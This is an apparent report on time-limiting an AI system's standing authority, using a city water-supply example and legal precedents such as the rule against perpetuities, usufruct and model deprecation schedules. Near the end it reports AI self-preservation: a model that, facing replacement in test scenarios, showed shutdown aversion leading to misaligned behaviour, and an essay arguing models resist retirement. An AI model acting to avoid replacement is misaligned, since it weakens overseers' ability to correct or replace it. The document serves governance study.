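# How to set a time limit on an AI system's standing authority

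## Standing authority for AI systems and the rule against perpetuities

A standing mandate is a grant of authority that continues from task to task without renewal. Suppose a city council gives one to an AI system that runs the city's water and power supply. The system sets the pumping schedule, buys electricity, signs repair contracts up to a fixed sum and, in a shortage, decides which district loses supply first. A single council vote grants all these powers, and it would still apply in 2060. A human manager with the same powers would eventually retire or die, but the AI system has no such natural end, and its supplier can replace the underlying model while the grant stays in force.

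As the council has worded it, the grant of authority ends only if someone later decides to end it. The council could instead write an ending into the grant, based on years elapsed, turnover among the people who made the grant, change in what the system can do, or votes to renew. English courts faced a version of this problem in the seventeenth century, when landowners tried to control their estates long after death, and the judges measured the limit in human lives. An AI system has no lifespan to count, but much of the judges' reasoning still applies.

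The principal is the person, organisation or public that grants authority and can withdraw it (here the council, and ultimately the city's voters). An AI delegate is an AI system that holds authority to decide or act for a principal. The mandate is that authority, with its scope and conditions, and the measure is the quantity or event that determines when the mandate expires.

Authority is also different from capability. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* is a draft by Bucci and Lu for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops specifications for digital identity. Bucci and Lu define authority as the legitimate right to act and insist that no automated system generates its own. The water system may be technically able to shut the valve to a hospital, but only its mandate determines whether it is allowed to. When the mandate ends, the system loses the right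 to shut the valve but keeps the ability, so somebody still has to change the passwords.

### Expiry and revocation

A mandate expires automatically when its measure runs out, whereas revocation requires the principal to decide to withdraw it.

In practice the difference lies in what happens when nobody is paying attention. To revoke, a councillor has to notice a problem, get it onto the agenda, win a majority and find someone else to run the pumps. Suppose, purely for illustration, that in any given year there is a one in twenty chance of the council taking the matter up at all. The chance that twenty years go by without a single review is then 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. With a ten-year expiry in the grant the chance is zero, because by year ten either the council has voted again or the mandate is over. (Whether the new vote amounts to a real review is another matter.)

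Expiry also has a technical advantage over revocation. A revocation message has to reach whichever component checks the delegate's permissions. Bucci and Lu point out that a race between revocation and action is unavoidable. The council may withdraw the mandate just as the system is signing a contract under it. An expiry date can be part of the permission from the start, so a component with a working clock can enforce it even when the network is down. Some contracts will still be half signed when the permission expires, but everyone will know the date years in advance.

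Bucci and Lu recommend that a system refuse to act by default when it cannot confirm that it has authority. That is sensible for payments but a bad way to run a water supply's pumps, so a council that writes an expiry date into this mandate also needs operators ready to take over the controls on that date.

### The rule and how it works

The rule against perpetuities limits how long an owner can leave unsettled who will get the property. John Chipman Gray, an American legal scholar, gave the rule its standard wording in 1886: "No interest is good unless it must vest, if at all ..."

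A future interest in property "vests" when it becomes certain to belong to an identified person. According to the Irish Law Reform Commission's *Report on the Rule Against Perpetuities and Cognate Rules* (2000), the recipient must be known, any condition on the gift must be fulfilled and, if the gift is to a group, each member's share must be settled. The recipient need not have possession yet. If a will leaves a house to a widow for her life and then to her nephew Tom, Tom's interest vests at once, although he may wait thirty years to take possession.

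The "life in being", or measuring life, is a person alive at the time of the gift whose death starts the last part of the period. The terms of the gift often identify this person. The UK government's explanatory notes to the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* give the example of a gift to "the first of A's great-great-grandchildren to play chess with B". B is the measuring life because the condition can only be met while B is alive.

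Two other gifts in those notes illustrate the rule. In one, X leaves property by will to the first of A's children to reach 21. The period starts when X dies, and A is the measuring life. If A dies thirty years after X, the period is 30 + 21 = 51 years. A can have no more children after that, so even a baby born in the last week of A's life will turn 21 within the period. The same reasoning holds however long A outlives X. (For a child conceived but not yet born when A dies, the law adds the months of gestation.) A lawyer can therefore know on the day X dies that the gift is valid.

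The other gift goes to the first of A's children to become a doctor, and none of them has done so yet. Suppose A again dies in year 30, leaving a two-year-old who becomes the first to qualify, at 26. That would be in year 54, three years too late. Nobody can rule this out at X's death, so at common law the gift is void from the start, even if A's eldest daughter is in her final year of medical school.

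This insistence on certainty had some silly results. In *Re Wood*, which the Law Reform Commission calls the case of the magic gravel pit, a man left property to those of his descendants who were alive when his gravel pits ran out. The pits ran out six years after his death, but the gift still failed because, on the day he died, it was possible that the digging would take more than 21 years.

Parliament softened the rule for gifts made on or after 16 July 1964 by introducing "wait and see", under which a gift fails only once it is clear that it cannot vest in time. The medical student therefore gets her property when she qualifies.

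Either approach could apply to a mandate. Suppose the council had granted authority "until the network upgrade is complete". A lawyer applying the strict common-law rule would reject that wording before the vote, because the upgrade might never finish. Under wait and see, the council would let the mandate run and check at some limit whether the upgrade had finished. This preserves many harmless arrangements, but it requires someone to check when the limit arrives, and the council can't count on that with a long mandate.

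### Where the twenty-one years came from

The period of "lives in being plus 21 years" developed without a plan, over a century and a half of litigation that began with a family quarrel.

In 1647 the Earl of Arundel had six sons, and the eldest, Thomas, was mentally incapacitated and unlikely to marry. The Earl put a 200-year term in one of his estates in trust for his second son, Henry. If Thomas died without a male heir during Henry's lifetime, so that the earldom came to Henry, the estate was to shift to the next brother, Charles. Thomas died first, without a male heir, but Henry, by then Duke of Norfolk, kept the estate, and Charles sued.

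Lord Chancellor Nottingham found for Charles in 1682, in what became known as the Duke of Norfolk's Case, although the three senior judges who sat with him disagreed. In *The Arguments Of the Right Honourable, the late Lord Chancellor Nottingham*, printed in 1685, he condemned true perpetuities because they "pretend to such a stability in human Affairs" as does not exist. He thought the shift to Charles was different because it had to happen within Henry's lifetime or not at all. One objection was that if one life is acceptable, a hundred years should be too. He replied that he would stop "wherever any visible inconvenience doth appear".

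That does not set a number. Powell, in *Perpetuities in Arizona*, a 1959 address to the state's lawyers, reads it as an invitation to draft longer and longer arrangements and let the courts decide which go too far, and lawyers accepted the invitation.

| Year | Case | Period the court allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1682 | Duke of Norfolk's Case | One life |
| 1697 | *Lloyd v Carew* | Two lives plus one year |
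| 1736 | *Stephens v Stephens* | One life plus the minority of someone alive when that life ended |
| 1797 | *Long v Blackall* | One life, with a period of gestation before and after it |
| 1805 | *Thellusson v Woodford* | Nine lives, none of them beneficiaries |
| 1833 | *Cadell v Palmer* | 28 lives plus 20 years |

The twenty-one years in the rule were originally an heir's minority. *Stephens* allowed a gift to wait until an heir came of age, which was then at 21. *The rule against perpetual trusts* (Wilde, 2021) explains the whole period as letting an owner provide for everyone he knew personally, and then for the next generation until they grew up. By the time of *Cadell v Palmer*, the period no longer depended on a child. The settlement in that case used twenty years in gross, meaning a fixed term not tied to anyone's life. Powell reports the court's theory that this term did not exceed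 the minority already permitted.

After *Thellusson*, an owner could choose people with no stake in the property as the measuring lives, the people whose lifetimes determine the time limit, as long as it was feasible to find out when the last of them had died. In *Re Villar* (1929), the Court of Appeal accepted a list of well over a hundred descendants of Queen Victoria. But in *Re Moore* (1901), a woman's trust failed for uncertainty because she had tried to use everyone alive at her death. Somebody must likewise be able to tell when an AI system's mandate has run out. Legislatures later addressed this difficulty for trusts by offering fixed terms, such as 90 or 125 years.

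### How far the comparison goes

The comparison is strongest on the rule's original purpose. According to the notes to the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009*, judges developed the rule to curb one generation's control over property that later generations would use. In the city example, after twenty years, the councillors who voted for the mandate have left office, the engineers who could run the pumps by hand have retired, and the priorities for a shortage are still those the old council wrote for a smaller town. Lawyers call the equivalent problem in property the "dead hand". An owner cannot foresee changes in taxes, families or the economy, and cannot respond to them after death. Councillors who have left office are not much better able to respond to changes in the city.

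The Law Reform Commission accepted that this was the best modern argument for the rule and still recommended abolishing it. Its reasoning is a problem for anyone who wants time limits on AI systems. The rule strikes down a trust because an interest might vest too late, whether or not the trust has become unwise. The Commission argued that giving courts a power to vary trusts would deal better with changed circumstances. It also quoted the American scholar W. Barton Leach, who said that in every twentieth-century case he could recall, competent drafting would have got the client what he wanted within the rule, which means the rule mostly caught people with bad lawyers.

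The Commission was probably right about family trusts. A trust usually has beneficiaries with money at stake, who have every reason to go to court when its terms stop making sense. The city's residents have no comparable reason to go to the council. Each has only a tiny interest in who schedules the pumps, and while the taps work they may not notice that the terms are out of date. The case for expiry is strongest where nobody in particular would apply to change the terms. Leach's complaint still holds, though, because a limit that principals can avoid with a well-chosen phrase will bind only those who are careless.

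The rule also fits poorly because it limits when an interest begins, not how long it lasts, as Tiffany stresses in *The Law Of Real Property and Other Interests In Land*. Applied literally to the city's mandate, it would require the AI system to start work by a certain date but would then let the system continue for a thousand years.

A lesser-known English rule fits better. The rule against perpetual trusts, as Wilde explains, restricts how long a settlor can keep a fund tied to a non-charitable purpose, such as the upkeep of a grave. *Lloyd v Lloyd* (1852) established the rule in a case about two directions for maintaining a tomb. The first told the people who held life interests in the property to maintain the tomb out of the income, and it was valid because it ended with their lives. The second told trustees to keep using rents for the tomb with no time limit, and it was void. In a later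 case, *Re Howard*, the court upheld an annuity for two servants to look after a parrot, to last until the second of them died, so the delegates' own lives limited the arrangement. If an AI system took the servants' place, there would be no life to count, and only the 21-year period would remain. That period has little to recommend it here, since the judges borrowed it from the older rule against perpetuities without openly discussing whether it suited tombs. Even this rule limits only how long money stays tied to a purpose, not how long anyone manages it, and trustees come and go in the meantime.

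The biggest difference is that a testator is dead and can't react to events, while an AI delegate can. The water system reacts all day, so the fear of frozen instructions applies less to its mandate than to a will, and mainly to the parts the system has no power to change. But over twenty years, an AI system's decisions can change the position of the people who might want to overturn its mandate, which a will cannot do. By then the system has signed the supply contracts, the city has let go of the staff it made unnecessary, and the council would have to judge it by operating records that are largely its own. As a living principal, the council can still revoke the mandate at its next meeting, which a disappointed heir could never do, but how useful that power is after twenty years depends on whether the city still has anyone else who can run the pumps.

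## How the law set a period when there was no human life to measure

If the council copied the common-law period into its grant, the water system's authority would last for a life in being plus twenty-one years, and someone would have to say whose life. The AI system doesn't have one, and the city is a corporation that has already outlived its founders. Courts and legislatures have faced this problem before with companies, towns, dogs and (since 1988) computers. Sometimes they let people measure the period by a stranger's life, or counted only the twenty-one years. Later they estimated how long a suitable life would have lasted and wrote that number into the law.

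### Whose life could count

The reasoning that let owners use long lists of strangers as measuring lives goes back to the seventeenth century. *Understanding the Measuring Life in the Rule Against Perpetuities*, a 1974 note in the *Washington University Law Quarterly*, quotes a judge who in 1670 compared the people named in a gift to candles. If all the candles are lit at the start, the gift is valid, because the wait ends when the last one burns out, however many there are.

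The life had to be human. In *Re Kelly* (1932), the Irish High Court refused to count the lives of dogs. The judge reasoned that if dogs counted, the next testator would pick a carp or a tortoise and tie up property for well over a century. He admitted that his logic would also defeat a gift that waited for the death of a single butterfly. His worry was sensible, even if the butterfly result sounds absurd, because an owner could extend the period by choosing a longer-lived species.

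The US Supreme Court said in *Fitchie v Brown* (1908) that corporations could not be measuring lives either, presumably, the note suggests, because a corporation may last for ever. In 1834 a Maryland court had accepted that an enslaved person could be a measuring life, although the law then treated that person as property. A measuring life had to belong to a mortal human, whether or not the law recognised that human as a legal person. A statute that made AI systems legal persons would put them in the same position as corporations, with no death from which to measure the period.

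English courts tolerated measuring lives that were hard to trace. In *Re Villar*, the Court of Appeal accepted Queen Victoria's descendants as measuring lives, though it knew that about 120 of them were scattered over ten countries and that nobody was certain whether the last Tsar's children were alive. The judges said that the difficulty of tracing them might never arise. In 1943, in *Re Leverhulme*, a court upheld the same formula but warned lawyers to stop using it. American authorities are stricter. Under the 1940 *Restatement of Property*, the American Law Institute's summary of American law, a gift would fail if it were measured by the lives of everyone in a telephone directory or of the residents of a particular orphanage.

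Living royals are easier to follow, because newspapers report their deaths. Gary Watt's textbook summary of the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* quotes a clause of 20 May 1940 that sets a period ending twenty years after the death of the last of George V's descendants living on that date. The youngest was three at the time. If she outlives the rest and dies at 100, the period will have lasted about 97 + 20 = 117 years. If it isn't practicable to trace the measuring lives of an older trust, the Act lets the trustees sign a deed saying so and use a fixed period of 100 years instead.

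### Companies that named nobody

Companies often sign long agreements without naming any measuring life. The best-known example is *Symphony Space, Inc. v. Pergola Properties, Inc.* (New York Court of Appeals, 1996). According to Casebriefs, a website of case summaries, a property company called Broadwest sold a building containing a theatre to Symphony Space in 1978 for $10,010, well under its value. Broadwest leased back the part outside the theatre for $1 a year and paid $10 for an option to buy the building back on certain dates, including one in 2003. In 1987 Pergola, which had taken over Broadwest's interest, tried to use the option.

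The court held that the option was void. Both sides were corporations and the contract named no lives, so the period was 21 years from 1978, and a purchase in 2003 would have come about four years too late. New York still applies the common-law requirement of certainty at the outset, so that one late date invalidated the whole option, even though Pergola had acted in year nine.

A lower New York court repeated the point in 2009, in *Bleecker Street Tenants Corp. v. Bleeker Jones LLC*. Where the parties are corporate and the document states no measuring lives, "the perpetuities period is simply 21 years". (The state's highest court reversed *Bleecker* in 2011, but over whether the rule covers options to renew a lease.)

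Without a human life to measure, only the twenty-one years of the formula remain. That number reflects the age of majority, which does not apply to a property company. Still, a short default has some merit, because parties who say nothing get a modest period and anyone who wants longer has to ask for it in writing.

A column in NYREJ, a New York property trade paper, reports that lawyers have used US presidents and their children as measuring lives, and that one agreement in the columnist's office used a New York Giants quarterback. In Alberta, oil and gas companies routinely use the descendants of Elizabeth II. A city council could do the same for its water system. If it picked a 25-year-old quarterback and he lived to 80, the period would be the remaining 55 years of his life plus 21 more, or 76 years in total, a length unrelated to the condition of the water system.

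Even the 21-year period alone would not necessarily limit the council's grant. In *U.O.T.S. Inc. v DeBaron Assoc. LLC*, someone argued that a 99-year lease with no measuring life should end after 21 years. The New York court disagreed because the tenant's interest had vested on the first day. A mandate that starts at once would be exempt for the same reason, so a council that wants its grant to end has to apply the 21 years to how long the authority lasts.

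### Ninety years, and what it was for

In 1986 American reformers published the Uniform Statutory Rule Against Perpetuities, a model law for state legislatures. For gifts that would have failed at common law, it used "wait and see" with a flat period of ninety years, so nobody had to identify measuring lives. Its principal drafter, Waggoner, explained the figure in *The Uniform Statutory Rule Against Perpetuities* (1988), in answer to critics who thought the number came from a drafting trick.

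On his account, measuring the period by real lives takes too much work, all of which a fixed date avoids. Lawyers first have to agree on whose lives count. Some would include everyone whose life could affect whether the gift vests. Others prefer a set list of the donor, the beneficiaries, and the beneficiaries' parents and grandparents. People can enter or leave the group through marriage, divorce or adoption, and each change can lead to litigation. Someone then has to keep track of every member until they die, including the oldest, because they might outlive the younger ones.

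To find the date, the drafters estimated how long real lives would usually have lasted. The period nearly always depends on the youngest person in the group, who in a family trust is likely to be the donor's youngest living descendant. The drafters took four imaginary families, assumed that the donor died between 60 and 90, and found that this descendant would be about six years old on average. A six-year-old American could then expect to live about another 69 years. Adding the traditional tail gave the period:

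69 + 21 = 90 years.

Jesse Dukeminier, a law professor and the model law's most persistent critic, thought the ninety years were instead a clone of the "twelve healthy babies" device, in which a lawyer picks a dozen newborns from long-lived families and uses them as measuring lives. Leach had condemned the device as a way to tie up property for about a century.

Waggoner replied with a calculation. An average newborn could expect to live 75 years, which suggests a period of 75 + 21 = 96 years, uncomfortably close to ninety. But the device waits for the last of the twelve to die, and the longest-lived of twelve people does much better than the average. If only one baby in eighteen reaches a certain age, the chance that at least one of twelve does is 1 − (17/18)¹², or about 50%. Using proper actuarial tables, Waggoner put the life expectancy of the last survivor at 92, so the device would give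 92 + 21 = 113 years. Ninety is well short of that. (Any measure that waits for the last member of a group behaves like this. A mandate that lasted until the final councillor who voted for it had left would run longer on a large council than on a small one, even if individual councillors served equally long.)

Dukeminier's other, more serious charge was that the ninety-year period increased the dead hand's practical reach by about 50%. He cited inquiries to three law firms about how long their trusts lasted. Waggoner answered that for the traditional period to average only sixty years, the youngest person in a typical group would have to be about 38, with 39 years left to live. He thought a family with a 38-year-old would probably also include that person's child, who might be six.

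He also argued that the length hardly mattered, because the period was a safety margin. Suppose a man dies at 75 and his will eventually gives his property to the grandchildren who reach 30. For each of the four families, Waggoner worked out when the youngest grandchild would turn 30 and how long Dukeminier's preferred method of choosing measuring lives would have allowed.

| Family | Years until the youngest grandchild turns 30 | Years allowed | Years left over |
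|---|---|---|---|
| I | 5 | 72 | 67 |
| II | 15 | 82 | 67 |
| III | 25 | 92 | 67 |
| IV | 35 | 96 | 61 |

Waggoner has the stronger argument on family trusts. The grandchild turns 30 on the same day whether the law allows ninety years or five hundred, so the unused years give the dead man no extra control.

However, the reply works only because the gift ends on its own, once the grandchildren grow up. Dukeminier was probably wrong that a generous maximum lengthens ordinary trusts by half, but a standing mandate has no natural end. A city always needs water, so a grant of authority to run its supply would last for the full ninety years of the "safety margin."

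A period measured by lives also grows as people live longer. American life expectancy at birth rose from 47 years in 1900 to 75 in the 1980s, according to Waggoner, so the old period grew by decades without any legislature deciding that it should. Owners had not become correspondingly better at predicting the future. A flat period of ninety years at least stays the same until a legislature amends it.

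### A hundred and twenty-five years, or no limit at all

England first made a fixed period optional, allowing settlors from 1964 to choose up to 80 years instead of lives in being. The Alberta Law Reform Institute says in *Perpetuities Law* (2016) that it rejected the same option in 1971, partly for fear that people would use it to delay vesting. In England, however, many settlors found 80 years too short and kept using royal lives clauses.

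The Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, therefore proposed a single period of 125 years that nobody could vary. It reasoned that this was probably the longest period a royal lives clause could produce (a descendant who dies at 100 would give 121 years), and that a long period would partly satisfy people who wanted to abolish the rule. The Commission described the limit as a "long stop" and expected tax to end most trusts sooner. Parliament adopted the figure in 2009.

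Neither reason has much to do with how far ahead an owner can see. The Law Commission took the most aggressive drafting available as its benchmark, which Waggoner had insisted he did not do in choosing ninety years. The Commission's approach was a practical way to get lawyers to give up royal lives clauses, but it doesn't justify letting an AI system run a water supply until the middle of the next century.

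Gallanis (2000), in *The Rule Against Perpetuities and the Law Commission's Flawed Philosophy*, argued that the Commission should have gone further and considered abolishing the rule. He saw the problem as balancing the present generation's freedom to control property against that of later generations, and argued that experience in Canada and the United States undermined the rule's economic rationale.

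Manitoba abolished its rule against perpetuities in the early 1980s, and a leading Canadian trusts scholar later told the Alberta Law Reform Institute that he knew of no resulting problem that the rule would have prevented. Alberta kept a reformed version of the rule, and the Institute found only eleven related court decisions there in 44 years. Two of them struck something down, and both concerned commercial deals under the older law.

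A case from Saskatchewan, another province without the rule, points the other way. A sizeable estate (the *Moore Estate*, unrelated to the English *Re Moore*) went into a perpetual trust for small annual gifts to animal protection and student scholarships. The gifts used only a little of the income, and the rest accumulated. The executor had a strong personal reason to ask a court to change the terms, because he faced running the trust for the rest of his life and his descendants would have to run it after him. In 2013 the court found that it had the power to change them, but adjourned to wait for valuations and news of long-lost relatives. In early 2016 the estate was still waiting for directions. The Institute points out that the court's power was adequate, but concedes that a perpetuity rule might have settled things faster and more cheaply.

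The Institute put four maximum periods to the public: 40, 80, 125 and 150 years. Alberta already used 40 years for some interests, such as a right to take land back if a condition fails, and 80 for commercial options. The 150 years came from New Zealand's Law Commission, which wanted to allow for longer lives and let existing trusts finish naturally. (New Zealand's Parliament settled on 125 years in its Trusts Act 2019.)

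New Zealand's proposal limits how long a trust lasts, which is the kind of limit a mandate needs. The English Commission had rejected a limit on duration because a settlor could order the trustees to put the property into a new trust on the last day. New Zealand's proposal addresses this by requiring the property to go outright to an owner at the end. A council would have to close the same loophole, because a grant might otherwise contain a clause that starts an identical grant when it expires.

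Some purposes outlast any sensible time limit. Alberta's legislature exempted trusts that pay for cleaning up oil and gas sites from its 75-year limit, because trustees would otherwise have had to wind them up and set up new ones each time it ran out. A city's need for water is just as lasting. But an AI system managing the supply might decide which district loses water in a drought, a power that a clean-up fund doesn't have, and the city can keep its water service without keeping the same grant of authority.

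### Counting generations

Waggoner's next large project returned to real lives. He was the reporter for the *Restatement (Third) of Property*, and the volume that the American Law Institute published in 2011 proposes a period based on generations. A trust should end no later than the death of the last measuring life. The measuring lives are the donor and any beneficiaries who are no more than two generations younger than the donor, which in a family usually means children and grandchildren. It makes no difference whether they were alive when the donor set up the trust, and there are no extra 21 years. (If the trust currently benefits only one named person from a younger generation, that person's life is the measure.)

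A donor of 70 might have a grandchild five years after creating the trust. If that grandchild lives to 85 and is the last to die, the period is 5 + 85 = 90 years. Another donor of 70 may have a youngest grandchild aged 30 and no prospect of more. If that grandchild is the last to die, at 80, the period is 50 years. The period thus depends on the family that has to live with the trust, whereas a fixed number of years would be the same for both families. However, somebody has to keep a family tree, and when the period ends, the remedy is for a court to modify the trust.

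A Restatement has no force until a court or legislature adopts it, and American states have mostly been moving the other way. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, states raced to repeal or weaken the rule after a 1986 change in federal tax law, and the result is "an unprincipled mess". The idea of deriving a legal term from generations is much older than the Restatement. In 1789, Thomas Jefferson used mortality tables to conclude that a law should last nineteen years.

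### Rights for life, held by a town

Roman lawyers faced a problem closer to the council's. A usufruct is the right to use someone else's property and keep what it produces, such as the crops from a field, without consuming the property. It normally ended when the holder died. If someone's will left the usufruct of a field to a town, the owner might never get the field back.

In a passage that survives in the *Digest*, the collection of legal writings that the emperor Justinian issued in 533, the jurist Gaius concluded that the town should have the usufruct for a hundred years, because that was the limit of a long-lived person's life. Another jurist, Modestinus, wrote that if someone drove a plough over a town, as he said had happened to Carthage, it stopped being a town and lost the usufruct as if by death. The right therefore ended when the town was destroyed or after a hundred years, whichever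 came first, so the owner could rely on the hundred-year limit even if the town survived.

A different part of the *Digest* counts a town's usufruct as only thirty years, for the purpose of valuation. Roman law reserved a quarter of an estate for the heir, so lawyers had to value gifts that would pay out over time. They used a table of ages, which gave thirty years for a person under twenty, and they applied the same figure to a town. Article 619 of the French Civil Code makes thirty years the actual limit for a usufruct that does not belong to an individual.

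Roman lawyers therefore had two numbers for the same immortal holder, one based on the longest life they could imagine and the other on a working estimate of how many years a young person had left. Similarly, English reformers based their 125 years on the longest period that royal lives could produce, while American reformers based their ninety on an ordinary six-year-old. Anyone who replaces a lifespan with a number has to choose between the extreme case and the typical one, and that choice can change the answer by a factor of three.

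Of all these arrangements, usufruct resembles the water system's mandate most. In both, a holder that will not die controls someone else's property for a limited time. The main difference is that the holder of a usufruct keeps the proceeds. A company that improves a field needs time to earn its money back, which is a good reason for a term as long as thirty years. The AI system has no investment to recover. Its supplier may well have one, but the council can pay the supplier under a contract without extending the system's authority.

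### Copyright when the author has no lifetime

In Britain and the United States, copyright in most new works also depends on a human life, lasting until 70 years after the author dies. But American law treats a company as the author of works its employees make for it, and a company has no natural lifespan. Section 302(c) of the US Copyright Act therefore protects these works for 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first.

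The second figure, 120 years from creation, limits how far the company can extend the term by delaying publication. Suppose a studio's staff write a script in 2000. If the studio publishes it in 2010, copyright lasts until the end of 2105. If the studio waits until 2040, 95 years from publication would run to 2135, but the 120-year limit ends protection in 2120.

Britain went further in the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which set a rule for works that a computer generates "in circumstances such that there is no human author". The copyright goes to whoever made the arrangements for creating the work, and it expires 50 years after the end of the year in which the work was made. A jingle that a computer generates in 2026 is protected until the end of 2076, while one written that year by a composer who dies in 2076 is protected until the end of 2146.

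The UK may abolish the fifty-year term. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the government said it would prefer to remove the protection unless it received evidence that the provision did some good. Legislators wrote the provision for machines nearly forty years ago, and it has been little used, so it is more helpful for drafting a time limit than for choosing its length. The term runs from the making of the work, so it can be calculated without a lifetime or a substitute for one.

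In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US federal appeals court instead treated the lack of a lifespan as a reason to refuse copyright to an image whose applicant had named an AI system as the only author. Congress had tied the length of copyright to an author's life, and machines don't have lives in that sense. The court took this, along with several other reasons, as evidence that Congress had never meant to give the right to a machine. A council could reason similarly and give an AI system no standing authority, but if it does grant authority, it has to choose another way to set the time limit.

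### Five tests for a substitute

The five tests below for a good substitute for a lifespan are this report's own, drawn from these cases, as no court or statute lists any. None of the periods above passes all five for a grant like the council's.

1. The holder cannot move the measure. This was the trouble with the tortoise, and the reason for the 120-year limit in American copyright. It rules out a mandate that expires after so many hours of operation if the AI system, or its supplier, can reset the meter.

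2. Anyone can read it. The trust in *Re Moore* failed this test. A resident should be able to find out whether the water system still has authority without having to ask the water system.

3. Its length suits the risk. Twenty-one years suited an heir's childhood, and 125 suited lawyers who were used to royal lives clauses. For the council, the useful question is how long an unexamined grant can run before the town, the staff and the system have changed enough to make it dangerous. That could be two years for deciding who loses water in a shortage and ten for reading meters.

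4. It tracks the people affected. The quarterback fails this completely. A fixed term can match the rate at which residents and officials come and go, but only if whoever chose the number guessed that rate correctly. The generation-based period does best, since it follows the people who live under the arrangement.

5. It runs out without anyone acting. A calendar date does, provided that whatever checks the system's permissions has a clock. The generation-based period does not, because someone must follow the family and then go to court. The same difficulty will affect any measure that follows people closely, since somebody has to keep the count, and after twenty years the most convenient record-keeper may be the AI system itself.

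## What the time limit applies to: versions, copies, sub-agents and lasting decisions

Suppose the council gives its water system authority from 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2037. In that time the supplier will probably retrain the model more than once, run copies of it on several servers and replace it with newer models. Whether "the system" still has authority in 2036 then depends on what the council applied the time limit to.

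The time limit could apply to any of four things. A set of weights is the file of numbers a model learns in training, which determines how it responds. A running instance is one copy of the model at work on a computer. A named role, such as "Water Controller", is a position different models can fill in turn. The grant is the resolution the council passed on a particular day.

The weights seem the wrong thing to put a time limit on, because they can't buy electricity or close a valve by themselves, even though they are what the supplier trains and stores. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus two layers of software: a harness, which turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to it, and a scaffold, which gives it tools and memory. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) separates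 the agent from its authority. It uses one record for the agent, another for the delegation, and a third for the "session", a live instance of the agent acting under that delegation.

The table applies a ten-year limit to each candidate, on the assumption that whenever the wording requires a new authorisation, a busy official issues one for the standard ten years.

| The limit applies to | Retrained after 4 years | Copied after 4 years | Replaced after 4 years | Restored from storage after 12 years |
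|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | New ten years | Six years left for each copy | New ten years | Expired |
| Running instance | New ten years at the next restart | New ten years for the copy | New ten years | New ten years |
| Named role | Six years left | Six years left for whichever copy fills the role | Six years left | Expired |
| Grant | Six years left | Six years left for all copies | Six years left | Expired |

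A limit on the weights works for a restored model, because the file is identical to the one whose time ran out. It fails when the model is retrained, because even a small adjustment changes the weights. The city would need a new authorisation every time the supplier fixed a fault, and officials would soon start issuing them automatically. A limit on the instance is worse, because anyone able to restart the software could reset the ten-year limit.

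The role and the grant give the same answers in the table, but the role is easier to get around. A new mayor gets a full term, and officials may assume that a new Water Controller does too. Someone could also abolish the role and create a "Water Manager" with the same powers. If the limit belongs to the grant, neither move matters, because anything that acts under the resolution loses its authority in 2037. The council still needs the role to say which system may act, and a credential that only one copy can hold at a time if it wants only one controller. (Whether a heavily retrained model should keep the remaining years is a separate matter, which depends on what the model can now do.)

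### Retirement as a lifespan

Models arguably have lifespans already, because developers retire them. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which covers the Claude models, and from OpenAI's list of shutdowns on its API, which other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models. Each model's age is counted from the date in its full name.

| Model | Date in name | Retirement date | Age in months | Recommended replacement |
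|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 | GPT-6 Luna |

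If the mandate ended with the model, the council would have to vote again every one to two and a half years, much more often than a human manager retires. At first sight, the model's lifespan is a better measure than the length of a quarterback's career.

One problem is that the supplier chooses the retirement date for its own reasons. Anthropic says in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that it retires models because the cost of keeping them available rises roughly in line with their number, which has nothing to do with the state of a city's pumps. The notice is also short. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models, and OpenAI at least six months for generally available ones, unless safety or compliance concerns require less. A city with 60 days to replace the operator of its water supply will almost certainly take whatever replacement the supplier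 recommends.

A model may also have several retirement dates. GitHub (2026) scheduled Claude Opus 4.6 for removal from its Copilot coding assistant on 1 September 2026, while Google Cloud lists the model's retirement as no sooner than 5 February 2027. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, eleven months before its API shutdown.

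Retiring a model does not destroy it either. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* announced that paying users could still talk to it and developers could apply for access. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown. Anthropic has also committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". Courts rejected corporations as measuring lives because they may last forever. Anthropic may too, so a stored model could come back decades after its mandate ended.

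Even if a model is permanently retired, any authority the council has given to its role, such as Water Controller, passes to the next model in that role, and nobody at city hall may notice the change. Google already replaces the model behind a name. It automatically sends requests for its deprecated Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reproduces a notice of 2 November 2026 that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro will go to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December. Some names are designed to change models, such as the "auto-updated alias" described in Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle*, which always points to the latest stable version of a model.

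On Anthropic's and OpenAI's APIs, by contrast, requests to a retired model fail. That at least forces someone to act, but it is likely to be an engineer at the supplier, who changes one line of configuration without a council vote.

Some people think retiring a model wrongs it. Fiora Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, argues that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to retirement. Anthropic treats the welfare question as speculative but reports a related safety problem. In fictional test scenarios where Claude Opus 4 faced replacement and had no other recourse, its aversion to shutdown led it into "concerning misaligned behaviors". Both concerns are reasons to keep the expiry of a grant separate from the retirement of a model. When a grant expires, the system loses its permission to run the pumps, but nobody has to switch off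 or delete a model.

### Resets

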